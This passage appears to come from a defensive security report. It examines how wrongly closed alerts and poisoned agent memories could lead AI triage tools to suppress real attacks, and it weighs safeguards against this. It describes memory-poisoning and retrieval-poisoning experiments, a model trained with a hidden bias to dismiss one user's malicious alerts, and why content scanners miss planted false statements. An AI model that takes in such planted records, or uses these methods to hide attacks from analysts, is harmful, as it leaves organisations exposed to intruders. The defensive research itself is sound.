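No published experiment appears to have tested the whole chain, in which someone gets an attack closed as harmless, a tool derives a rule from that closure, and the rule hides a later attack. Researchers have tested parts of it. Pandey and Bhujang got language models to dismiss attacks, as did Canale, but none of them passed the wrong verdicts to a tool that derives rules. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) also goes no further than the verdict. Its attacker plants misleading material, such as a ticket comment, and succeeds if a security assistant fails to escalate the incident. Other researchers have put false records into an agent's memory and measured what the agent did later, mostly in tasks unrelated to security alerts.

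A shortage of suitable data may partly explain the gap. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, most datasets in this field label events as attacks or harmless but don't include analysts' verdicts. Microsoft's GUIDE dataset includes verdicts on real incidents, but not details of the investigations behind them. Researchers could still test the chain in a simulator like Canale's by marking a few attacks as harmless during the warm-up.

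### False statements in ordinary language

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, a memory system for AI agents, on a benchmark that hides the answers to questions in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer as part of a normal conversation. For example, one set gave the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of all memories, but they cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

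For each question, Aegis retrieved the 15 memories that matched it best. The false memories reused the question's wording, so one of them always ranked first, and on average three of the 15 were false. The 1.2% figure is therefore a poor measure of their influence. An intruder's false closures could have the same advantage without careful wording, because a second alert about the same laptop and activity resembles the first.

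Aegis screens every memory before storing it, but it didn't reject any of the 360 false memories. It checks the format, looks for passwords and other secrets, applies rules for detecting hidden instructions, and can use a language model to judge the memory. In a separate test, the full screening process caught 83% of instructions hidden in material an agent might read, and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words.

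A scanner can recognise a hidden instruction because it contains a command, such as one to ignore earlier orders. A false statement that someone has 15 playlists contains no command and reads the same as a true one, so the scanner could reject it only by checking it against the real number. A false closure comment such as "authorised backup test, confirmed with the owner" poses the same problem. Hundreds of honest closures may contain those words, so a scanner can't detect from the wording that nobody asked the owner this time.

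The system's other defence ranks memories partly by where they came from. In simplified form, the score is:

score = (similarity weight × similarity) + (trust weight × trust)

Memories from the user's own conversations had a trust score of 0.7, and those from untrusted sources, including all the false memories, had a score of 0. At the default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, this gave genuine memories a lead of 0.105. A false memory needed to be 0.175 more similar to the question to close that gap (0.105 / 0.60), and the false memories were 0.32 more similar. Karunanidhi then tried weights of 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust, which raised the required difference to 0.544.

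| Contents of the memory | Ranking by source | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No false memories | Not part of this test | 85% |
| False memories added | Off | 30% |
| False memories added | Default weights | 32% |
| False memories added | Higher trust weight | 47.5% |
| True answers from untrusted sources, no false memories | Off | 86% |
| True answers from untrusted sources, no false memories | Higher trust weight | 4% |

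The higher trust weight helped against the false memories, but it also made true information from untrusted sources impossible to find. It would probably help even less against manipulated closures, because they come from analysts' accounts, which there is every reason to trust. Lowering the trust in all closures would also make the legitimate ones that the tool needs hard to find.

The fall from 85% to 30% probably overstates the danger to a triage agent in one respect. The model in this test had to answer from the retrieved memories alone, but a triage agent can also search the logs.

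### What an agent can check for itself

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) found that being able to check claims helped agents with only some of them. The agents looked for weaknesses in software rather than triaging alerts. They consulted a library of 8,651 write-ups on exploiting such weaknesses, in which the researchers had planted one false write-up for each task. A typical false write-up acknowledged that a weakness existed but claimed that a protective feature made it useless to an attacker.

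The tasks were 11 challenges from hacking competitions and 11 real vulnerabilities. Most tests used Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and some used GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Park and colleagues counted the false write-up as accepted if the agent's strategy depended on a claim that appeared only in it.

In the comparison between models, when no correct write-up was available, Claude accepted the false claim in all five of its challenges, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini accepted it in all nine of theirs. In four of those nine, the false claim led the agent to dismiss a real weakness. In the others, the agent looked for a weakness that didn't exist or attacked the right one in the wrong way.

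The results on real vulnerabilities depended heavily on the model's existing knowledge. Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three well-known vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. It accepted the claims about seven vulnerabilities that were disclosed too late to be in its training data. It rejected the claim about one other recent vulnerability, in the database Redis, because of its knowledge of how the relevant part of Redis worked. An earlier model had accepted that claim.

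Park and colleagues conclude that agents reliably reject a claim when the code in front of them contradicts it, and sometimes reject it when only their general knowledge contradicts it. If neither does, they accept the claim. The evidence is partly circular, because the researchers sorted the real vulnerabilities into these groups partly by whether the agent had accepted the claim. But the distinction is useful for closures. If a closure comment says that a download went to the company's own server, an agent can check the address in the logs. If it says that Jack had permission to use ScreenConnect, the logs will usually show only that Jack used it. Permission separates a benign positive from an attack, so the most important claim in a false closure may be one the agent can't check.

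None of the agents looked up the exact version of the software or tested how it behaved, though both checks might have been possible. When Park and colleagues told an agent to separate what it had verified from what it had only read, its acceptance of false records fell from 100% to about zero on five challenges. That agent could rely on the source code instead. A triage agent that can't verify someone's permission has no such alternative, so the same instruction would probably lead it to send more cases to analysts.

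Retrieving several write-ups helped only if at least one was correct. After a case is wrongly closed, a single laptop's history might contain no correct record.

These results could understate the risk from closures, because an agent has more reason to doubt a stranger's write-up than a colleague's verdict, but the experiments didn't compare the two.

### From several records to one policy

The benchmark in *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to deriving a rule from several closed cases. In it, an agent reads a few records of past work, writes a general policy from them, and uses that policy in later decisions.

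One example concerns duplicate requests to a customer support team. A genuine record describes merging two tickets whose account and order numbers match. Three forged records describe good results from merging tickets from unrelated orders with no matching account. The agent must then decide whether to merge other tickets. In the comparison condition, it learns from the same genuine record and three more genuine ones, which support keeping unrelated tickets separate.

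Pan and colleagues counted only questions that a model answered correctly both without memory and after learning from the comparison records. They also tested misleading sets of records that contained no forgeries. The table shows the share of multiple-choice answers that changed to the one the attacker wanted, for the least and most affected of six models.

| What the researchers changed | Records the agent learned from | Answers changed |
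| --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced three genuine records with forged ones | 4 | 19% to 79% |
| Used genuine records that gave a misleading picture of when an action was appropriate | 6 | 47% to 71% |
| Kept a misleading selection of genuine records | 4 out of 9 | 52% to 84% |
| Put the misleading genuine records last | 6 | 37% to 95% |

Forged records affected Claude Sonnet 5 the least and Gemini 3.7 Flash the most. When the models had to answer in their own words, the figures for forged records ranged from 25% to 83%.

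The result for selected records suggests that reading only part of the history can mislead a tool. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept to the correct behaviour on 96% of the questions when it could read all nine records, but on 29% when it read only the misleading four. Splunk's similarity model also uses only part of the history by design, since it learns from false-positive tags and ignores confirmed attacks.

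Three forged records out of four is a high share. If a detection rule produced 50 closures a month, three forged ones would be 6%, and Pan and colleagues didn't test a share that low. But a tool may have only a handful of closures about one laptop, and an intruder who controls the laptop could be responsible for most of them. The agent also had no way to check whether a record was genuine, so these figures don't show how well an agent with access to logs would do.

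Defences did little against the forged records. The records changed 66% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers with no defence and 61% with the best of five defences. A keyword filter made no difference because the forged records, like the false playlists, contained nothing for a filter to recognise.

### Correct records that produce bad rules

An attacker may not need to plant a false record to mislead an agent. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents unusual problems whose correct solutions would fail on ordinary problems. Each problem came with a warning of terrible consequences if the agent used another method. The agents turned these cases into general rules. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 91% to 40% for an agent using GPT-4o, and from 99% to 29% for one using the newer GPT-5.4. On medical questions, accuracy fell less with GPT-5.4 (from 93% to 69%) than with GPT-4o (from 87%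 to 43%).

A correct closure could cause the same problem if a tool turned one authorised ScreenConnect session into a lesson about all remote access. The effect might be weaker, because closure comments rarely contain warnings of disaster. But agents can write over-general lessons even without an attacker. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that lessons an agent wrote after a single task often helped with similar tasks but did harm when the agent applied them elsewhere. Broad, vague lessons did the most harm. Wrong verdicts can also enter memory by accident. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites earlier work in which an automatic evaluator's errors left an agent with false memories.

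One experiment seems to show the opposite. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, attacked a defence that writes a security rule after each attack it detects. They hid an instruction that got an agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The defence correctly classified this as harmful but wrote too broad a rule. The agent then completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, compared with 50 of 50 without the planted episode. It still resisted the original attack in all 60 trials, and five other attempts to corrupt the defence failed.

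The planted episode made this defence stricter, and nothing the researchers tried made it miss attacks. That is reassuring about this design but not about suppression. The system learns from harmful events and writes rules about what to refuse, so an overly broad rule blocks legitimate work, and users will complain. An overly broad suppression rule would hide attacks, and probably nobody would complain.

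Noor and Jiang reduced the problem by testing each new rule on eight invented legitimate requests before saving it, and narrowing any rule that was too broad. This fixed nine of ten broad rules.

### Attack records relabelled as benign

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest in subject to alert triage. A small language model, Mistral 7B, classified network connections after reading the five most similar examples from a store of 2,000 labelled ones. The researchers copied attack descriptions, relabelled the copies "Benign" and added them to the store.

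The performance measure was macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms and gives equal weight to each type of traffic. The score fell from 0.270 to 0.265 when the false records were equivalent to 1% of the store, and to 0.167 at 30%. One or two false records changed nothing across 499 test connections.

The test wasn't designed to find the smallest number of false closures an attacker needs, so it doesn't show that an attacker needs dozens. The researchers didn't aim the false records at particular test connections, so the system probably never retrieved one for most of the 499. If an intruder repeated the same activity from the same machine, the system would be much more likely to retrieve the earlier false record. The system also performed poorly before the false records were added. XGBoost, an ordinary classifier, scored 0.678 on the same connections, so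 it is hard to draw conclusions about a capable triage agent.

Apurba and colleagues tried to catch the false records by checking whether each one resembled others with the same label. At 30%, the full set of defences lowered the score slightly, to 0.154, partly because it also pushed useful records down the ranking. A better version might catch an obvious attack that someone had closed as harmless, but it would have little to detect if the intruder had staged the activity to look routine.

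### How the false record gets in

Most of these researchers placed the false records themselves, so their results don't show how hard it would be for an attacker to plant them. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) contrasts AgentPoison, which assumes the attacker can write to the agent's memory or knowledge store, with MINJA, which needs only ordinary queries. In MINJA, the attacker's queries lead the agent to save misleading reasoning, which the agent retrieves when someone later asks a similar question.

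In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) used a document that looked like normal project instructions but contained code. An agent using GPT-4o ran the code, which created records of supposedly successful past tasks, some of which had skipped safety checks. A small number of these bad records then made up a large share of what the agent retrieved for ordinary work.

MINJA resembles a manipulated closure more closely than MemoryGraft does, because the system writes the false record through its normal process. MemoryGraft depends on the agent running an attacker's code, so a team could block it by restricting what the agent may execute. Once the false record is in place, though, MemoryGraft and a manipulated closure pose a similar problem. Srivastava and He assume an agent that imitates past successes without checking where they came from, and Elastic's Pattern Finder has instructions to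 treat an analyst's closure reason as true.

### A model trained to dismiss Alice's alerts

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, trained a bias into the weights of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, whereas the false records described so far were text that someone could find and delete. They used about 1,000 invented alerts with correct labels and another 100 about a user called Alice, which were all malicious but labelled benign. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert about Alice in a separate test set.

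| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, before training | 0% | 0% |
| The same, after training on correct labels only | 20% | 71% |
| The same, after training that included the false labels | 100% | 100% |
| Overall accuracy, before training | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Overall accuracy, after training on correct labels only | 96% | 86% |
| Overall accuracy, after training that included the false labels | 82.7% | 82.7% |

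The false labels can't account for all the dismissals, since Qwen3 already missed 71% without them. The accuracy figures also raise doubt about whether the bias was specific to Alice. Before training, Qwen3 scored 17.3% and never called one of Alice's alerts benign, as would happen if it called every alert malicious. Both models later scored exactly 82.7%, which is 100% minus Qwen3's earlier score. The simplest explanation is that the models had started calling every alert benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the models treated malicious alerts about other users, which would settle the question.

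A security team could look for this kind of bias by giving the model the same malicious alert under different users' names. If the model labeled only Alice's version benign, the team would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier one, whereas in Microsoft's lesson store it could delete the sentence about Alice.

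## How many manipulated closures are enough, and which safeguards raise the number

Vendors rarely publish how many closures their tools need before they propose or apply an exclusion. An invented rule can show how the number depends on an entity's history. Suppose a tool excludes an entity once analysts have closed at least k of the entity's cases as false positives and those cases make up at least a share q of all its closed cases. No vendor has said that it uses this rule or the values below.

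### A rule that counts closures

An entity has F honest false positives and T true positives on record. An attacker adds m manipulated closures, all recorded as false positives. The tool then excludes the entity if both of these hold:

F + m ≥ k

(F + m) / (F + m + T) ≥ q

Rearranging the second line gives F + m ≥ qT / (1 − q). The attacker therefore needs m manipulated closures, where m is the smallest whole number that is at least k − F and at least qT / (1 − q) − F. If both bounds are zero or less, the honest closures have already triggered the exclusion.

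With k = 3 and q = 0.9, the share requirement becomes F + m ≥ 9T, or at least nine false positives for every true one. If the entity has one honest false positive and no true positives, two manipulated closures are enough. If it also has one true positive, the attacker needs eight, which makes nine false positives out of ten closures.

| Honest false positives | No true positives | One true positive | Two true positives |
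| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

An intruder doesn't need to manipulate any closures for an entity with ten genuine false positives and at most one true positive. The tool has already excluded that entity, so the intruder only has to take it over.

### Why rarely seen entities are the weak point

A single true positive protects an entity far more than a higher q does. With no true positives, the false-positive share is 100% from the first closure, so raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 has no effect, and only the minimum count k prevents immediate suppression.

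Most entities with few closures have no true positive on record. If 4% of alerts were real and they were spread evenly, about 88% of entities with three closures would have none (0.96³), compared with about 29% of entities with 30 closures. If an intruder takes over an ordinary office laptop, its record will therefore usually be short and contain nothing that contradicts a false closure.

Three false positives out of three are weak evidence that the next alert will be false. Even if only 37% of a laptop's alerts were false positives, three in a row would be false about 5% of the time. To rule out a false-positive share below 90% with the same confidence, the tool would need 29 false positives in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. An attacker who started with one genuine false positive would then need 28 manipulated closures instead of two.

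TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports that a manual review takes half an hour, so 29 cases would take analysts more than 14 hours for each entity, compared with an hour and a half for three. A minimum of three is fairly cautious compared with the one published example, Sentinel's 2021 recommendation, which rested on only two.

Manipulated closures are harder to get when each one reflects a separate judgement. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate incidents, says that second-tier analysts typically recognise 85% to 90% of real threats under time pressure. Two analysts judging independently would therefore both miss the same intruder about 1% to 2% of the time. If staged activity persuaded four analysts in five, again judging independently, it would get two wrong closures 64% of the time, but 28 in a row only about 0.2%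 of the time.

But closures are often not independent. Analysts read earlier cases, and Defender lets them classify a whole group of alerts at once, so twenty-eight closures might all come from one mistaken judgement. A tool should at least count a group closed together as one closure. The safeguards below work best when they make each further judgement independent.

### What each safeguard blocks

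The table compares five safeguards against the ways an attacker can get a wrong closure.

| Safeguard | What it can block | What it leaves open | Cost in analysts' time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closures from several analysts | One stolen analyst account, one insider, one person's mistake | Staged activity or misleading text that persuades everyone | Low for each case, but alerts continue until enough people have closed one |
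| Independent evidence for each closure | Staged activity, misleading text, an unsupported comment from a stolen account | An attacker who controls the source of the evidence | High, with an outside check for every closure |
| Narrow scope | No wrong closures, but it limits what they can hide | Every route | More exclusions to maintain, and some false alarms return |
| Expiry | No wrong closures at first, but the attacker must obtain new ones | Every route, each time | New investigations whenever an exclusion expires |
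| Approval by someone who closed none of the cases | One stolen analyst account, one insider | Evidence that also persuades the approver | Moderate, with one check for each exclusion |

### Several analysts and one shared mistake

Requiring closures from two analysts isn't enough in the example with one honest false positive. One analyst made the honest closure, and an attacker can make the other two from a second analyst's stolen account. To prevent this, the tool would have to count at most one closure per analyst. With k = 3, the attacker would then need two accounts or have to mislead two people.

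A small team might have only two analysts on duty, so collecting three analysts' names could take weeks. Nobody does extra work on any case during that time, but the false alarms continue.

Having several analysts' names on the closures also means little if they all approve the same AI agent's verdict. Tsegai and colleagues tested an agent that investigated each alert three times and took a majority vote. It dismissed 54.2% of the attack alerts, more than a simpler single-pass design did. Voting doesn't help much if each run makes the same kind of mistake.

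The five designs in that study shared a model and had access to the same logs. All five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. Given each design's miss rate, all five would have missed only about nine of the same alerts if their errors had been independent.

Their disagreements could still be useful. For 199 of the attacks, or 88%, at least one design escalated the alert. A tool could count a closure towards an exclusion only if all five designs classified the alert as harmless. This rule would still have let through the 12% of attack alerts that all five misclassified, and it would have held back 143 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Those 143 could still be closed in the ordinary way, so the main drawback would be that some good exclusions would start later.

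### Evidence from outside the alert

A closure has independent evidence only if something other than the alert and its surrounding logs supports it, such as a list of approved scanners or an answer from an engineer's manager. An analyst's comment about the manager's answer isn't enough, because the tool or another person has to be able to check the answer itself.

This is the only one of the five safeguards that directly addresses staged activity. It fails if the intruder also controls the source, for instance by answering from the engineer's account. Three closures that cite the same old approval count as only one piece of evidence.

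Checking every closure would be impractical. Peters and Hencinski (2021) use made-up figures to describe a day at the monitoring company Expel in which about 500 alerts reach analysts. If each outside check took ten minutes, checking them all would add about 83 hours of work a day. A team could instead wait until an entity reached the threshold, then check only the closures behind the proposed exclusion. Five proposals with three closures each would take two and a half hours to check.

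AI agents can do part of this work if they are instructed to keep investigating when evidence is missing. Tsegai and colleagues' redesigned agent could dismiss an alert only if it found positive evidence of harmless activity or had investigated thoroughly enough to justify closing it. It missed far fewer attacks than the other designs, but it sent analysts 44 to 99 more alerts per 1,000. At half an hour each, these would take about 22 to 50 hours to review, although some were attacks that the other designs had dismissed.

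### Narrow exclusions and wide counting

Narrowing an exclusion can make it easier to trigger. Suppose a laptop has one true positive for malware and one false positive for port scanning. If the tool counts all the laptop's closures together, it takes eight manipulated closures to trigger an exclusion. If the tool counts port scanning separately, the malware case no longer counts and two are enough.

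The tool could avoid this by counting true positives across the whole entity while limiting the exclusion to one detection rule and one kind of activity. The attacker would then need eight closures to get only a small blind spot. Some harmless entities would take much longer to qualify, particularly those with an old true positive unrelated to the current alerts.

How a product combines conditions also affects an exclusion's scope. In the exclusion form that Google Cloud describes for Google SecOps, a second value in the same row widens the exclusion because either value will match, while a new conditional statement narrows it because both statements must match. An engineer who wants to exclude a service account only at its usual address must put the address in a separate statement.

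Mistakes are easier to make through the API. Google Cloud's *Manage rule exclusions* explains that every exclusion needs a query, even if the engineer wants to filter only on values the rule calculates. In that case, it suggests a query that matches every host name, so that only the other filters narrow the exclusion. If someone later removed those filters and left the query, the exclusion would cover every detection from the rules it applied to.

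Even a condition that names one file may be easy to meet. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that half of the file paths and names in Sigma's exclusions identified a specific file but could be matched by an ordinary user's program. Only 18.4% identified a specific file and required higher privileges to match. They recommend leaving those alone and spending review time elsewhere.

### Expiry and what the tool remembers

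An expiry date on an exclusion makes the attacker repeat the work only if the tool also stops counting the closures that justified the exclusion. Otherwise the tool will find the same three false positives the next morning and create the exclusion again.

Suppose exclusions last 90 days and each renewal needs three new false positives. The attacker needs two manipulated closures for the first exclusion, because one honest false positive already exists. Those two would be enough if the exclusion were permanent. With the 90-day limit, keeping the entity excluded for most of a year would take three renewals, each needing up to three more manipulated closures. The total would be as many as 11, or eight if an honest false positive occurred before each renewal.

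True positives should stay in the count for longer. If the tool also dropped them after 90 days, an intruder could wait out a quiet quarter and then need only two or three manipulated closures for an entity that once required eight.

For 100 exclusions, renewing each one every 90 days would return about 1,200 alerts a year to analysts. Investigating them all fully would take 600 hours. Many would go faster because the team already knows the machine and the likely explanation, but that familiarity also makes an analyst less likely to question the explanation. A team could set shorter renewal periods for new exclusions and longer ones for those it has checked against outside evidence.

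Some products make it easier than others to set an expiry. Elastic lets users set an optional expiry date when they add an exception. Google's rule exclusions have no such setting, so Google Cloud suggests adding a condition that matches only events with timestamps before a chosen date. The exclusion then stays enabled but no longer matches new events once that date arrives. The editing window may not display the condition properly, so a reviewer could easily overlook it.

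Google SecOps playbooks, which automate responses to alerts, handle expiry better. Google Cloud Community's *Implementing Intelligent Alert Suppression in Google SecOps* describes a table that stores each suppression's expiry time and the detection and case that led to it. A second table keeps the history after the suppression ends. If investigators later found a closure was false, they could look up its case number to see what it had suppressed. This is difficult with Sentinel's recommendations or Splunk's tags.

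### Approval that adds a second judgement

An approver who reads only the same record adds little, as with Sentinel's recommendations. Tsegai and colleagues found that asking an AI agent to review its own work made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong verdicts but reversed 79 correct ones. Another corrected 25 but reversed 132 correct verdicts, and its review turned 79 escalations into dismissals.

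Separating the roles worked much better. In the redesigned agent, the challenger had no access to the investigator's private reasoning, and the judge corrected 31 wrong proposals without reversing any correct ones.

The test subjects were language models, so the results don't show how people would behave, but they do suggest an easy experiment for a security team. The approver could first see the excluded entity, the events and the exact condition, and form a view before reading why colleagues closed the cases. This would stop a persuasive false comment from framing the decision, though it wouldn't expose activity that looks routine to everyone.

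Approval takes less time than checking every closure because it happens once for each exclusion. At half an hour each, 100 exclusions would take 50 hours. Practical 365 recommends enforcing approval through the system that deploys rule changes, but warns that the added complexity isn't feasible for every organisation. If the approver's account can also close cases, the tool must check that the approver closed none of the cases used to propose the exclusion.

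### Inspecting a sample of what a rule hides

All five safeguards can fail, so a team also needs a way to see what its exclusions hide. ALAC did this by passing analysts a random sample of the alerts it would otherwise have discarded. If an exclusion prevents alerts from being created, the team can rerun the rule on its logs without the exclusion and sample the additional alerts.

If the team inspects a share s of the hidden events at random, each malicious event has a chance of 1 − s of going unseen. The chance that all n malicious events go unseen is (1 − s)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one is:

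1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If there are five malicious events, the chance of seeing at least one is 76% if the team inspects a quarter of the hidden events and 41% if it inspects a tenth. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) says that the company's analysts evaluate a random 5% of the alerts its AI system processes. If a team sampled hidden events at that rate, the chance would be about 23%.

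An inspector may see a malicious event and not recognise it. If the inspector recognises one with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − sd)ⁿ. *SIR-Bench* gives a d of 85% to 90% for analysts, and at those rates a 25% sample catches at least one of the five events about 70% to 72% of the time. If staged activity misleads the inspector four times out of five, the figure falls to 23%, which a perfect inspector could match by reading one event in twenty.

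Even that calculation assumes a fresh judgement each time, so the inspector shouldn't see the old closures first.

Human review can also make detection worse, depending on where it happens. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security centre whose analysts are right about 90% of real attacks. When they review every alert, false alarms fall from 12.6% with minimal review to 0.7%, but the chance that a real attack leads to a response also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because each review is another opportunity to dismiss the attack. Sampling hidden events doesn't carry this risk, since an inspector who wrongly dismisses one just leaves it hidden.

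Besides catching one event, a correct verdict can lead to an exclusion being lifted. In the counting model, the excluded laptop had three false positives and no true ones. If an inspector records one true positive, the false-positive share drops to 75%, below the required 90%. The tool can then lift the exclusion automatically, provided it recalculates the share after creating the exclusion.

A team is also more likely to see events from a small exclusion if it samples each exclusion separately. Suppose a scanner's exclusion hides 2,000 events in a month, a laptop's exclusion hides five, and analysts have time to inspect 50. If they draw at random from all 2,005, they have about a 12% chance of seeing any of the laptop's events. If they sample each exclusion separately, they can inspect all five and still have time for 45 of the scanner's. For a similar kind of quality control, Peters and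 Hencinski divide Expel's daily work into lots, with alerts in one and deeper investigations in another.

The 50 inspections would take 25 hours a month at half an hour each, far less than the 1,000 hours needed to investigate everything the two exclusions hide. Short-lived exclusions on obscure machines would get the most attention, which they appear to need based on the counting model.

### Replaying attacks after each change

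Sampling can find an attack only after it has happened. A team can also create records of a simulated attack and check whether its detection rules still detect it after someone adds an exclusion. Google's Detection Engineering Agent has most of the parts needed for this, although Google designed it mainly to find attacks that no rule covers yet.

Google Cloud's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* and the agent's own guide describe the process:

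1. The agent reads a threat report or a plain-language description and extracts the attacker behaviour to test.
2. It writes artificial log events that represent this behaviour, labels them as a simulation, and sends them through the same pipeline as real logs.
3. A coverage check runs the customer's detection rules against the events. It returns the rules that matched, or an empty result if none did.

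Google keeps detections from simulated events out of cases, playbooks and risk scores, so a team can repeat the same test after every exclusion without sending analysts false alarms or triggering an automatic response.

Like Elastic's test attacks, a simulated attack wouldn't expose an exclusion for one office laptop if it came from another machine. The agent may not choose the laptop by itself, but Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* shows that the coverage tool accepts event records, so an engineer can supply ones that name the laptop. The API doesn't add the simulation label automatically, so an engineer who sends events directly through it must add the label.

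Suppose the team has excluded the laptop from the port-scan rule. A simulated scan from the laptop should not match that rule. The team should then simulate an intruder's possible next steps, such as stealing a password and copying files to an outside server. If other rules detect those steps, the exclusion has hidden only an early warning; otherwise, it has removed the only alert that would have revealed the intruder. Repeating the scan from a neighbouring machine would also show whether the exclusion covers more than the team intended.

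The check may not work for this purpose, because Google's exclusions are separate filters that act on a rule's matches, and Google doesn't say whether the coverage check applies them. If it doesn't, the port-scan rule will appear to work even though a real scan would produce no alert. A team can find out by excluding an invented machine and sending a simulated attack from it. If the check still reports a match, it is ignoring exclusions. An exclusion written into the rule's own text, as in the Google SecOps runbook, should take effect either way.

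The check also accepts only three attack descriptions or 40 artificial events at a time, and it examines events from the preceding hour. A rule that requires connections to fifty different ports might not fire on a batch that small, and the empty result would then reflect the limits of the test.

Google's separate test for exclusions is much narrower, because it only counts the past detections that an exclusion would have removed. It now covers 30 days, up from the two weeks that Google Cloud's *Configure rule exclusions* gave in September 2025. Google Cloud says the test is meant to show how well an exclusion suppresses detections "that shouldn't be generated", which assumes that the closures were right.

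Like the runbook's backtest, the exclusion test would count an intruder's scans from the laptop as false alarms if they had been wrongly closed. It would also show nothing about password theft or file copying if the intruder hadn't tried them yet. Replaying those steps could show that no other rule would catch them, but it couldn't show that the old closures were wrong. Someone would still have to find out what the laptop was doing to establish that.
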